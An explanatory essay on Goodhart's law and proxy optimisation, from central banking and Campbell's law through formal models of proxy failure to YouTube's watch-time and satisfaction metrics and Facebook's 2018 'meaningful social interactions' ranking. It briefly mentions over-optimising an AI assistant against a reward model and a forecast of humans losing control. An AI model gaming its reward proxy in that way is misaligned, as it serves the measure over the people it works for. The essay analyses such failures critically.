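# Proxy optimisation and institutional drift: how engagement, click-through and quarterly-return metrics can erode human control over systems

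## How a measure comes apart from the goal behind it

Proxy optimisation means running an organisation or a machine by a number that stands in for what people want from it. For example, parents and governments want children to learn, but nobody can observe learning directly, so schools set tests and treat the scores as a guide. While little depends on the scores, they are a fair guide. Once a government ties funding or teachers' pay to them, a school can raise its scores by teaching better or, usually with less effort, by drilling pupils on the kind of question the test contains.

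Learning is the *goal* here, meaning what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. The test score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. It becomes a *target* when people or machines earn rewards for raising it. *Proxy failure* happens when pushing the proxy higher undermines the goal, as when test drills replace so much teaching that pupils end up knowing less.

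Over ten years the same school might drop music, then shorten science lessons, then hire teachers mainly for their pupils' exam results. This is *institutional drift*, the gradual movement of an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose without any decision to abandon it. *Correction* means noticing that a system serves its goal badly and changing or stopping it. It depends on *human control*, which is people's practical ability, not just their formal right, to understand, change or stop a system. A head teacher with full authority over the timetable may be unable to use it if the school's budget depends on its exam scores and nobody keeps any other record of what pupils know. The same pattern occurs in banks, welfare offices and social media feeds, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has forecast that it could eventually lead people to lose control over society's direction.

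### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem came from central banking. In the early 1970s many central banks began to target the quantity of money as a way to control inflation. Economists can measure money in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. The United Kingdom adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, describes the results as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

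Goodhart's law is, broadly, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. By 1975, many of the old relationships between money and income had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened these relationships anyway, but in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns were worst for the measures of money that governments had chosen to target. He presented this as a rule at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists as the first reference to the law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart describes the rule as a throwaway joke based on only limited observation. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target,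 it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Goodhart later added that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set. Although they are best placed to correct a failing measure, they may therefore be reluctant to intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the figure.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in 1976. Campbell's law states that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could leave complaints unrecorded until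 they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to many earlier burglaries, possibly including some that other people had committed. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid private contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to items on the final test.

Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. Goodhart's version concerns a number losing its value as a guide, but Campbell's evidence also describes harm to the work being measured. The bargain with the burglar distorted the crime statistics and made the sentencing worse.

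### Four ways for the link to break

Both laws describe an outcome and leave the cause open. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four causes, which often occur together in practice.

Regressional failure can occur even when nobody behaves badly. A university that admits the applicants with the highest exam marks selects for luck as well as ability, because a very high mark usually takes both. The admitted students' later work will, on average, fall short of what their marks suggested. Every inexact measure has this flaw, so replacing one with another does not remove it.

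The extremal mechanism applies when a measure is pushed beyond the range of the available data. Suppose a university finds that, among researchers who publish between one and six papers a year, those who publish more also discover more. That finding is no reason to expect ten times as many discoveries from someone who publishes sixty as from someone who publishes six. The rule may have been too simple from the start, or conditions may be different at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads low at speeds above those it was designed for.

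In the causal case, someone acts on the measure, and the action weakens its link to the goal. For example, pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another. If a teacher trains them in general exam technique, their scores on both tests may rise, but the training changes one of the traits that linked the scores, so each becomes a poorer guide to the other. A teacher who alters the marks weakens the link more directly.

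Adversarial failure requires a second party with aims of its own. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague offered a bounty on dead rats, and later on rat tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Then rats without tails began to appear, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

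The remedy depends on the cause. A second exam would average out some of an applicant's luck, but counting the tails again would not have stopped the farms.

### What the errors look like

School test scores give a simple numerical example of the regressional case. Let G be how well a school teaches, and let E be an error unrelated to teaching, such as illness on the day of the test. The education ministry sees only the score M = G + E. Suppose G and E are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in M then comes from G and half from E, so the expected value of G for a school with score M is M/2.

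If the ministry picks the top 0.1% of schools by score, those schools average about 4.8 on the measure but only 2.4 on the goal, where the ordinary school is at 0. With perfect knowledge of G, the ministry could have picked schools averaging 3.4, so the proxy delivers about 70% of the possible gain. Tighter selection widens the gap between score and goal, but it also keeps raising the chosen schools' average on the goal.

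All of this depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. With a heavy tail, huge errors are still rare but occur far more often than a bell curve allows. As a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, we can suppose that one school in a thousand, regardless of how well it teaches, has an error of exactly 20, say because somebody falsified its results.

| Schools the ministry picks, by score | Average score, normal errors | Average goal, normal errors | Average goal, with one error of 20 per 1,000 schools |
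|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

Falsified records have little effect when a ministry awards prizes to the top tenth of schools based on their records. But when it picks only one in a thousand, all the winners have falsified records, and they teach no better on average than schools chosen at random. If the errors are truly heavy-tailed, even stricter selection doesn't help, because there are always larger errors further out.

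*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves the general result. The proof assumes that goal and error are independent, that the goal has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and that the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them accounts for nearly all of the total. Under these assumptions, as the cut-off score rises without limit, the expected goal value of whatever passes it falls back to the plain average, so extreme selection does no better or worse than picking at random.

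*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as the measure rises if the errors are normally distributed, but can turn negative if they follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. It also suggests that software that changes its own surroundings, such as a recommendation system that makes its users more compulsive, may produce heavy tails through feedback loops.

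The problem is worse when the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a scenario in which low goal values tend to come with large errors, and the highest scores go to the cases that serve the goal least. This assumption about the errors is plausible for some institutions, since a failing school, for example, has more reason to falsify its results than a good one.

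### When the proxy leaves things out

In the arithmetic above, a ministry that picks schools by a noisy score may pick badly, but its choice takes nothing away from any school. Real organisations have limited money and attention, so whatever they devote to raising a measure can't go to anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this trade-off mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

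In the model, a state of the world is a list of L features, and the person in charge wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations of features are achievable, and each feature has a minimum value. The person gives an optimiser a proxy that counts only J of the L features. The optimiser then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, in any way the constraint allows.

Their example is a ranking system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicted engagement (recorded activity such as clicks, comments and time spent). The designers care about advertising revenue (from clicks or watch time), engagement quality (how meaningful users' interactions are), content diversity and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure,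 so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the four features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below 0. Moving resources towards the proxy at first raises the total, which reaches 20, the most the constraint allows, when each feature is at 5. The proxy is then only 10, and the optimiser can raise it to about 14.1 by cutting diversity and wellbeing to 0. That leaves the total at about 14.1 too, lower than at the start. Developers see a similar rise and fall when they optimise an AI assistant too hard against a reward model, which is trained to predict human approval.

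The first theorem in the paper generalises the stripping. If the process settles down, every feature outside the proxy ends at its floor, since the optimiser could trade anything above the floor for a little more of the proxy. This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. A further theorem gives two conditions under which it is one:

1. The set of states that are both affordable and at least as good as any given level must be compact. Loosely, if somebody pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or undesirable.
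2. At least one omitted feature must have a floor so low that things become very bad before the feature reaches it.

For any level of value, however bad, a low enough floor then guarantees that the world ends up at or below that level. This holds whichever features the designers put in the proxy, as long as they leave some out and never revise it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) received generally positive reviews at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it. The meta-review lists three concerns: whether the results apply to current real-world settings, whether the conditions and results are transparent enough, and a third, more philosophical one. The philosopher Sven Neth has since challenged the conditions much more forcefully.

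### Better conditions for failure

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth keeps the model and the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong test. In one example, a world has two features, happiness and beauty, and its true value is their sum. Neither feature can fall below 0, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty cannot exceed 20. The best achievable state has about 3.3 of each, for a true value of about 6.6. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

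If this world started with 3 of each, the optimiser has reduced the total from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the optimiser has made a small improvement. Compactness holds in both cases, so the condition is too weak to separate harm from benefit. It is also too strong, because it rules out every situation in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. When Neth rescales the same example so that value always lies between 0 and 1, compactness fails, but the optimiser still drives the world away from its best state and into a corner.

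Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in any achievable state that is best overall, at least one feature outside the proxy is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires that some feature outside the proxy is above its floor today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds in the world that starts with 3 of each feature but not in the one that starts with 2 of each.

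This is an improvement, partly because people inside an organisation could try to apply it. A university department that rewards publication counts can ask whether it would be worse off than now if its papers had no significance at all, however many it published. It almost certainly would be. But neither paper can show when an organisation would reach that point. The theorems concern the end of the process, and an organisation that optimises its proxy only mildly may never get near it.

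Neth's framework also shows when a proxy is worth using. In the example with happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone falls about 2.4 short of the best achievable value. If the effort of working out and pursuing the true goal would reduce value by more than 2.4, the crude proxy is the better choice.

The obvious remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work. In their proof, people review the system at regular intervals and direct it towards whichever features matter most at the time, and value rises at each step until the most important features matter equally. The proof assumes that the optimiser wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. Neth objects that it also assumes people know how much every feature matters, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. A more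 modest approach is to watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, stop when they get worse, and look for a better proxy. This is still difficult, because harm may arrive late or have some other cause, and an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on.

### Pressure and restraint

The models have a single optimiser and leave out politics within organisations. John and colleagues, who work in neuroscience, economics and biology, began instead with cases from many fields. In their scheme, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. The regulator may be a government, a market or a population of peahens choosing mates by their tails, and the agents need not intend to cheat. Addictive drugs fit the scheme because they raise dopamine signals, which the brain uses as a proxy for value, whether or not the drug does the person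 any good.

They argue that regulators can rarely do without proxies. Nobody could keep a continuous count of the rats in Hanoi, or foresee every way residents would exploit a bounty on rat tails. A regulator that wants to choose consistently between options also has to rank them, which in practice means reducing many considerations to one scale.

On this account, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it without advancing the goal. Higher stakes increase the pressure. John and colleagues expect complexity to increase it too, because a complicated system is more likely to contain an easy workaround, but they acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

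Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. When schools inflate their grades, a higher grade can still indicate a stronger pupil. Some biological signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they advertise. Outside constraints on the regulator also help. Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) of a firm whose internal indicators lead it to make unusable products. Competitors would drive it out of business, and its managers know this. But this constraint is only as good as the market's own measure, profit, which Braganza points out is itself a proxy for welfare. Regulators that face few constraints, as in some public institutions, can keep using a failing proxy for a long time.

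Braganza thinks using several proxies at once is almost always useful, particularly if they capture different aspects of the goal. People then notice another aspect that the proxies miss and add a measure for it, a cycle called the "proxy treadmill". Collecting and checking each new measure takes time. Braganza's father, who worked in a hospital for many years, watched with dismay as staffing seemed to shift from medicine towards administration, with less and less time left for treating patients.

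## YouTube: from counting clicks to counting time to asking viewers

YouTube, Google's video site, has repeatedly replaced one proxy with another since 2011 and has explained most of the changes in public. Its ranking system chooses the videos on each user's homepage and in the "Up next" list beside the current video. In a 2021 account of the system, YouTube said its goal was to help people find videos that they want to watch and that will give them value. The company can't observe value, so it has relied in turn on clicks, minutes watched and viewers' star ratings.

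### From clicks to minutes

The engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. His team was using machine learning to maximise clicks, which according to Business Insider gave views a huge boost. But users often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what look like Wimbledon highlights and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan keeps trying other videos, and each disappointing one adds a click. Uploaders had learned what the system rewarded, and YouTube mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as an example in an August 2012 post about the old rankings.

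In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". Six months of argument followed, which Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, describe in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Many people at Google considered the idea close to heresy because they believed a search engine should send users to their destination as fast as possible. It would also reduce views, which creators cared about most, and would cost YouTube money at first, because the site then showed ads only before a video began.

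Two hypothetical videos show how the choice of metric changes the ranking. Video A has a misleading thumbnail and a click-through rate of 20%, meaning that 20% of its showings lead to a click, but viewers leave after half a minute on average. Video B has a click-through rate of 8%, and its viewers stay for an average of 6 minutes. Over 100 showings, A gets 20 clicks and 10 minutes of viewing, while B gets 8 clicks and 48 minutes. A system that ranks by clicks therefore puts A first, while one that ranks by minutes watched per showing puts B first, by 0.48 to 0.10.

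YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting viewing time in March 2012. In the announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the company likened its old method to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it. Views immediately fell by 20%. By August YouTube was favouring videos that lengthened a whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. It reasoned that longer viewing meant happier viewers, and added that longer sessions created more chances to earn revenue. In October YouTube extended the measure to search results.

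Accounts of the immediate effect differ, and only YouTube has the logs that could settle the matter. The company reported that total viewing time rose. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that average viewing per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but total time on the site fell.

### How the model predicts minutes

To rank videos by minutes watched, YouTube has to estimate in advance how long a user will watch each one. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the method. One neural network narrows the site's videos to a few hundred candidates for a given user, and a second ranks those.

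The second network ends in a logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. It works with odds, the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. From video B's 100 showings, an ordinary logistic regression would estimate odds of 8 to 92, or about 0.09. In training, YouTube's engineers instead gave each showing without a click a weight of 1 and each showing with a click a weight equal to the time the person went on to watch. B's 8 clicks then have a total weight of 48 and its 92 non-clicks a total weight of 92, so the odds become 48/92, or 0.52. That is close to B's true average watch time of 0.48 minutes per showing.

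The general rule takes a few symbols. Let N be the number of showings, k the number of clicks and T the total minutes watched. The weighted odds are T/(N − k), and the expected watch time per showing is T/N. If p = k/N is the click-through rate, then

odds = expected watch time / (1 − p).

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1 and the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. The regression's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so the live system exponentiates that output and ranks videos by the result.

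The approximation is always too high, and the error is largest for videos with high click-through rates. It overstates B by about 9% and A by 25%, so the formula still slightly favours clicks, though far too little to put A ahead. In a simulation in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, the estimate matched the true average almost exactly when 0.1% of showings led to a click. When 50% did, the estimate was 12.6 against a true average of 6.3.

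The method would work equally well for many other quantities, so somebody has to decide to use minutes. At a conference in March 2017, a questioner asked Paul Covington how the engineers chose. He called it "kind of a product decision", according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. He explained that the product division names a metric and the engineers increase it.

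### A billion hours a day

By then watch time had long been a target. In November 2012 YouTube's leaders announced that they wanted people to watch a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, ten times the existing level. Goodrow promised to resign if the company missed the deadline, and his name appeared beside the target at weekly staff meetings. Engineers looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 alone they found about 150. YouTube reached the target that autumn. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) presented the billion hours as a measure of people's enjoyment. WBUR (2019) attributed about 700 million of those hours to recommendations.

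Goodrow's favourite argument for watch time also shows what the metric misses. In his example, someone searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches the knot in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not leave the viewer able to tie one. Goodrow told his colleagues that he wanted to show the second video first, because viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a long video than all of a one-minute one. That definition treats watch time as the goal rather than a proxy for it. Call the short guide video C, and suppose that it has a click-through rate of 18% and that everyone who clicks watches the full minute. It averages 0.18 minutes of watch time per showing, so it ranks far below a long, funny video like B, even if all its viewers learned the knot.

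YouTube did accept some losses in watch time. In 2015 it began demoting tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after about three months it was higher than before the change, apparently because people had found something better to watch. A company that judged the change on its first three weeks might have reversed it.

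YouTube also rejected a 2016 proposal from Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, to keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but out of its recommendations. "We were so in the weeds trying to hit our goals", a former senior manager told Bloomberg, which spoke to more than twenty current and recent staff. A former executive said that lawyers had advised employees outside the moderation teams not to search for questionable videos, since knowing about them could weaken the company's legal position. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had spent two years working on its content problems.

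### Asking viewers

YouTube began adding satisfaction to its rankings in 2015. Wojcicki explained that two videos can each hold someone for ten minutes but leave them feeling quite different. Goodrow and a colleague told Arab News that they wanted to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing.

The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars, a measure it calls "valued watchtime". Since not everyone answers, a model predicts the ratings the others would have given. Engineers keep some answers out of the training data and compare them with the predictions. This can show that the model is wrong about people who answer surveys, but not whether people who ignore surveys feel differently.

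*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combined several measures. For each candidate video, a neural network predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Training one network on conflicting goals can make all its predictions worse, so the engineers added several sub-networks, called experts, and let each prediction draw on a different mix of them. In a live test, a version with eight experts raised time spent by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% over a smaller standard model. A standard model that used as much computation as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. A separate part of the network corrects for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top, which would otherwise make the system's past choices look like viewers' preferences.

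The system then multiplies the predictions together, giving each a weight. People tune these weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, and the weights can decide which video ranks first. The paper does not spell out the real formula, so the one here is only an illustration. Suppose that 10% of A's viewers, 50% of B's and 90% of C's would give four or five stars, and that a video's score is its minutes per showing multiplied by this share to the power w.

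| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Minutes per showing (w = 0) | Viewers giving 4 or 5 stars | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, misleading thumbnail | 20 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| B, long and funny | 8 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C, one-minute guide | 18 | 0.18 | 90% | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first, and ranking by minutes puts B first. At w = 1 the score is roughly valued watchtime, and B still wins because every extra minute adds to its score. C comes first only at w = 2, although it satisfies about 16 of every 100 people who see it and B satisfies 4. Engineers can use experiments to measure how each setting affects viewing time and ratings, but not to determine how many minutes a better rating is worth.

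### The demotion of borderline videos

Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, as YouTube acknowledges, because people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In January 2019 the company adopted essentially what Zunger had proposed. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or harmful. YouTube trains a classifier on their judgements, and its ranking system demotes any video that the classifier labels "borderline", however much viewers like it.

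YouTube says this led to a 70% drop in the time people in the United States spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. In 2021 it said that borderline videos watched through recommendations made up well below 1% of viewing, and it set a goal of keeping them below 0.5% of all views. At a billion hours of viewing a day, 0.5% of views would still come to 5 million hours if people watched those videos for an average length of time. The figures also depend on YouTube's own labels, and the 70% excludes viewing by subscribers and viewing in other countries.

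It is unclear how much engagement YouTube gave up. The company says that most viewers dislike borderline videos and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than average. But two people told Bloomberg that in early 2018 an employee had grouped videos from the "alt-right", a far-right political movement, and found that their engagement rivalled that of music, sports and gaming. (Someone familiar with the executive team didn't recall the experiment.) Both accounts could be right, since most people can dislike a kind of video that a minority watches for hours.

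### Do recommendations radicalise viewers?

A more serious charge is that recommendations gradually lead people towards extreme videos. YouTube replied in 2021, citing recent research, that what people watch on the site mostly reflects preferences also seen in their other online habits. Viewing records alone can't settle this, because someone who watches extreme videos may have gone looking for them. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) gives this as a reason to use "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate users under controlled conditions.

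In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Muhammad Haroon and colleagues ran about 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched videos of one political leaning, then recorded its homepage and followed a trail of "Up next" recommendations from a starting video. The recommendations leaned the same way as the videos the puppet had watched and grew more extreme along the trail, especially for right-leaning puppets.

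A browser that plays only partisan videos doesn't behave like most people, and a study that uses one can't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Using more than 150 accounts, they had several bots watch the same real person's past videos, so that all of them started with the same personalised recommendations. One bot then watched the videos that the person had gone on to choose, while the others picked from the recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations saw less partisan material than the real person had, and the difference was largest for heavy partisan viewers. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their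 partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly.

These findings are compatible, because recommendations can lean towards a viewer's politics and still be milder than what a committed partisan would choose unaided. Hosseinmardi's design is better suited to testing cause, and its results are evidence against the idea that recommendations have been the main source of extreme viewing since 2019. They can't rule out that the earlier system, which Zunger and others warned about, led viewers to extreme videos, because that system no longer exists and can't be tested.

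### What YouTube optimises in 2026

Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction matters most "after responsibility", and YouTube still seems to follow that order. *YouTube Algorithm 2026*, a guide by the marketing strategist Pritchard (2026), lists satisfaction's priority over watch time among the changes that YouTube has confirmed. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) reports that the company will also favour "originality" in Shorts, its feed of short videos. YouTube appears to rank mainly by predicted satisfaction, using clicks and watch time as evidence of it, and to hold back videos it considers low in quality. Details are scarce. The company declined to explain its "responsibility" metric to Bloomberg, and Fortune (2019) found that YouTube had not yet decided how a planned measure of "quality watch time" would work.

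Each change of measure fixed the fault that prompted it. Counting minutes penalises clickbait, and using ratings penalises videos that people regret watching. YouTube corrected a fault faster when it also hurt the business. It gave up a fifth of its views within about a year of recognising the problem with clicks, because Goodrow could argue that watch time would bring more viewing and eventually more advertising. Zunger's proposal needed no new invention, but YouTube took more than two years to act on it, through an advertiser boycott and a wave of bad press, because nobody got credit towards the billion-hour target for preventing harm.

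Outsiders can check what YouTube shows to a given account. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), researchers ran automated browsers from Kyrgyzstan, set to prefer Kyrgyz, and recorded recommendations on the homepage, in search, in autoplay and in the sidebar. Outsiders can also test YouTube's controls. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had sock puppets watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. The "Not interested" button removed 88% of such recommendations from the homepage, but 44% of the users they surveyed didn't know it existed. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied volunteers' real accounts and found that the same button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations. Participants also described watching "guilty pleasures" that they didn't want YouTube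 to recommend again, which is one argument for ranking by what people say they want.

It is much harder to establish whether viewers are more satisfied than they were in 2011. Researchers still have no routine access to the survey answers, the labels for borderline content or the weights, even after a Los Angeles verdict against YouTube and Meta in 2026.

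## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

Outsiders have to judge YouTube's ranking largely by what the company publishes. Facebook's is better documented because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on its civic integrity team, copied internal files before she left in 2021. She shared more than 1,300 documents, according to Gizmodo. Many of them concern Facebook's decision in January 2018 to start ranking posts in its News Feed, the stream users see when they open the app, by a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

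### Why Facebook wanted more interaction

In 2014 Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ordered teams to increase the minutes each user spent on the service by 10% a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The case against Mark Zuckerberg* (2021). On 11 January 2018 he announced a new goal for product teams, "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018), and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Three weeks later he said that use had dropped by roughly 50 million hours a day, which Facebook presented as a sign that the change was working (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*).

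Facebook publicly justified the change on the grounds of wellbeing. A month earlier, the company had reviewed research on social media in *Hard Questions* (2017) and stressed how much health and happiness depend on relationships. Zuckerberg added that watching passively was worse for people than interacting. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised to show more posts from friends and family and more that start a conversation, such as a friend's request for advice. Publishers and businesses would get less space.

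Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, according to internal memos. Users commented, liked and reshared less through 2017, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the Wall Street Journal report that first described these documents. The company never worked out why activity had fallen, though its teams suspected that professionally made video was displacing posts from friends. One employee gave both motives in a training video, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

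Both motives may have been sincere, but they call for different evidence. Finding out whether Facebook does people good requires asking them or tracking how they fare. MSI instead counted activity, which the company already logged.

### How the points worked

Facebook's staff had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes a December 2017 note in which they explained their method. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that people cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. They also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the people who received them would write, so the weights partly reflected what keeps people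 posting.

A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Metz reports 15 points for accepting an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then scaled the points by closeness, multiplying them by 0.5 if the two people were connected only by belonging to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

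Suppose a couple's photograph of their new baby gets 200 likes and 10 significant comments. It scores 200 + 10 × 30 = 500. An angry post about school admissions gets only 40 likes but starts an argument of 60 significant comments, so it scores 40 + 60 × 30 = 1,840. The admissions post still scores higher after the allowance for closeness, with 552 points, even if everyone who likes or comments on it is a stranger and the baby photograph's responses all come from friends, who count in full.

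A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, and messages and shares could also qualify by including a photo or video. "I am so sorry, Anna" and "You are an utter disgrace" would each earn 30 points. For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones were those with an emotional, informational or practical impact, which cannot be judged from the length of a comment.

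Facebook's software had to order posts before anyone had reacted to them, so it relied on predictions. If it ranked posts simply by expected points, a 1% chance that a user would write a significant comment would count as much as a 30% chance of a like.

Facebook also added a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. The full formula is not public, but invented numbers show how such a term can outweigh the user's own predicted actions. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on a post and a 2% chance of resharing it without text. Those actions are worth 0.3 and 0.1 expected points. If each reshare would draw ten significant comments further along, those comments add 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points, or 1.8 at the rate for strangers.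 Most of the post's score would then come from the predicted reactions of people the user may never have met. In the 2017 survey, many users had put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as a matter between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change" because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its rankings. She also said the company had run three tests on some users before the launch.

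### What users, publishers and parties reported

The change worked by its own measure. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the posts were more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

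In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's staff found something similar in their own data. In November a researcher there reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation does not prove that the ranking was responsible, because a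 provocative story might attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking. The researcher was more worried about the incentive, which "does not appear to be aligned with our mission".

Political parties said they acted on that incentive. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. Facebook staff heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

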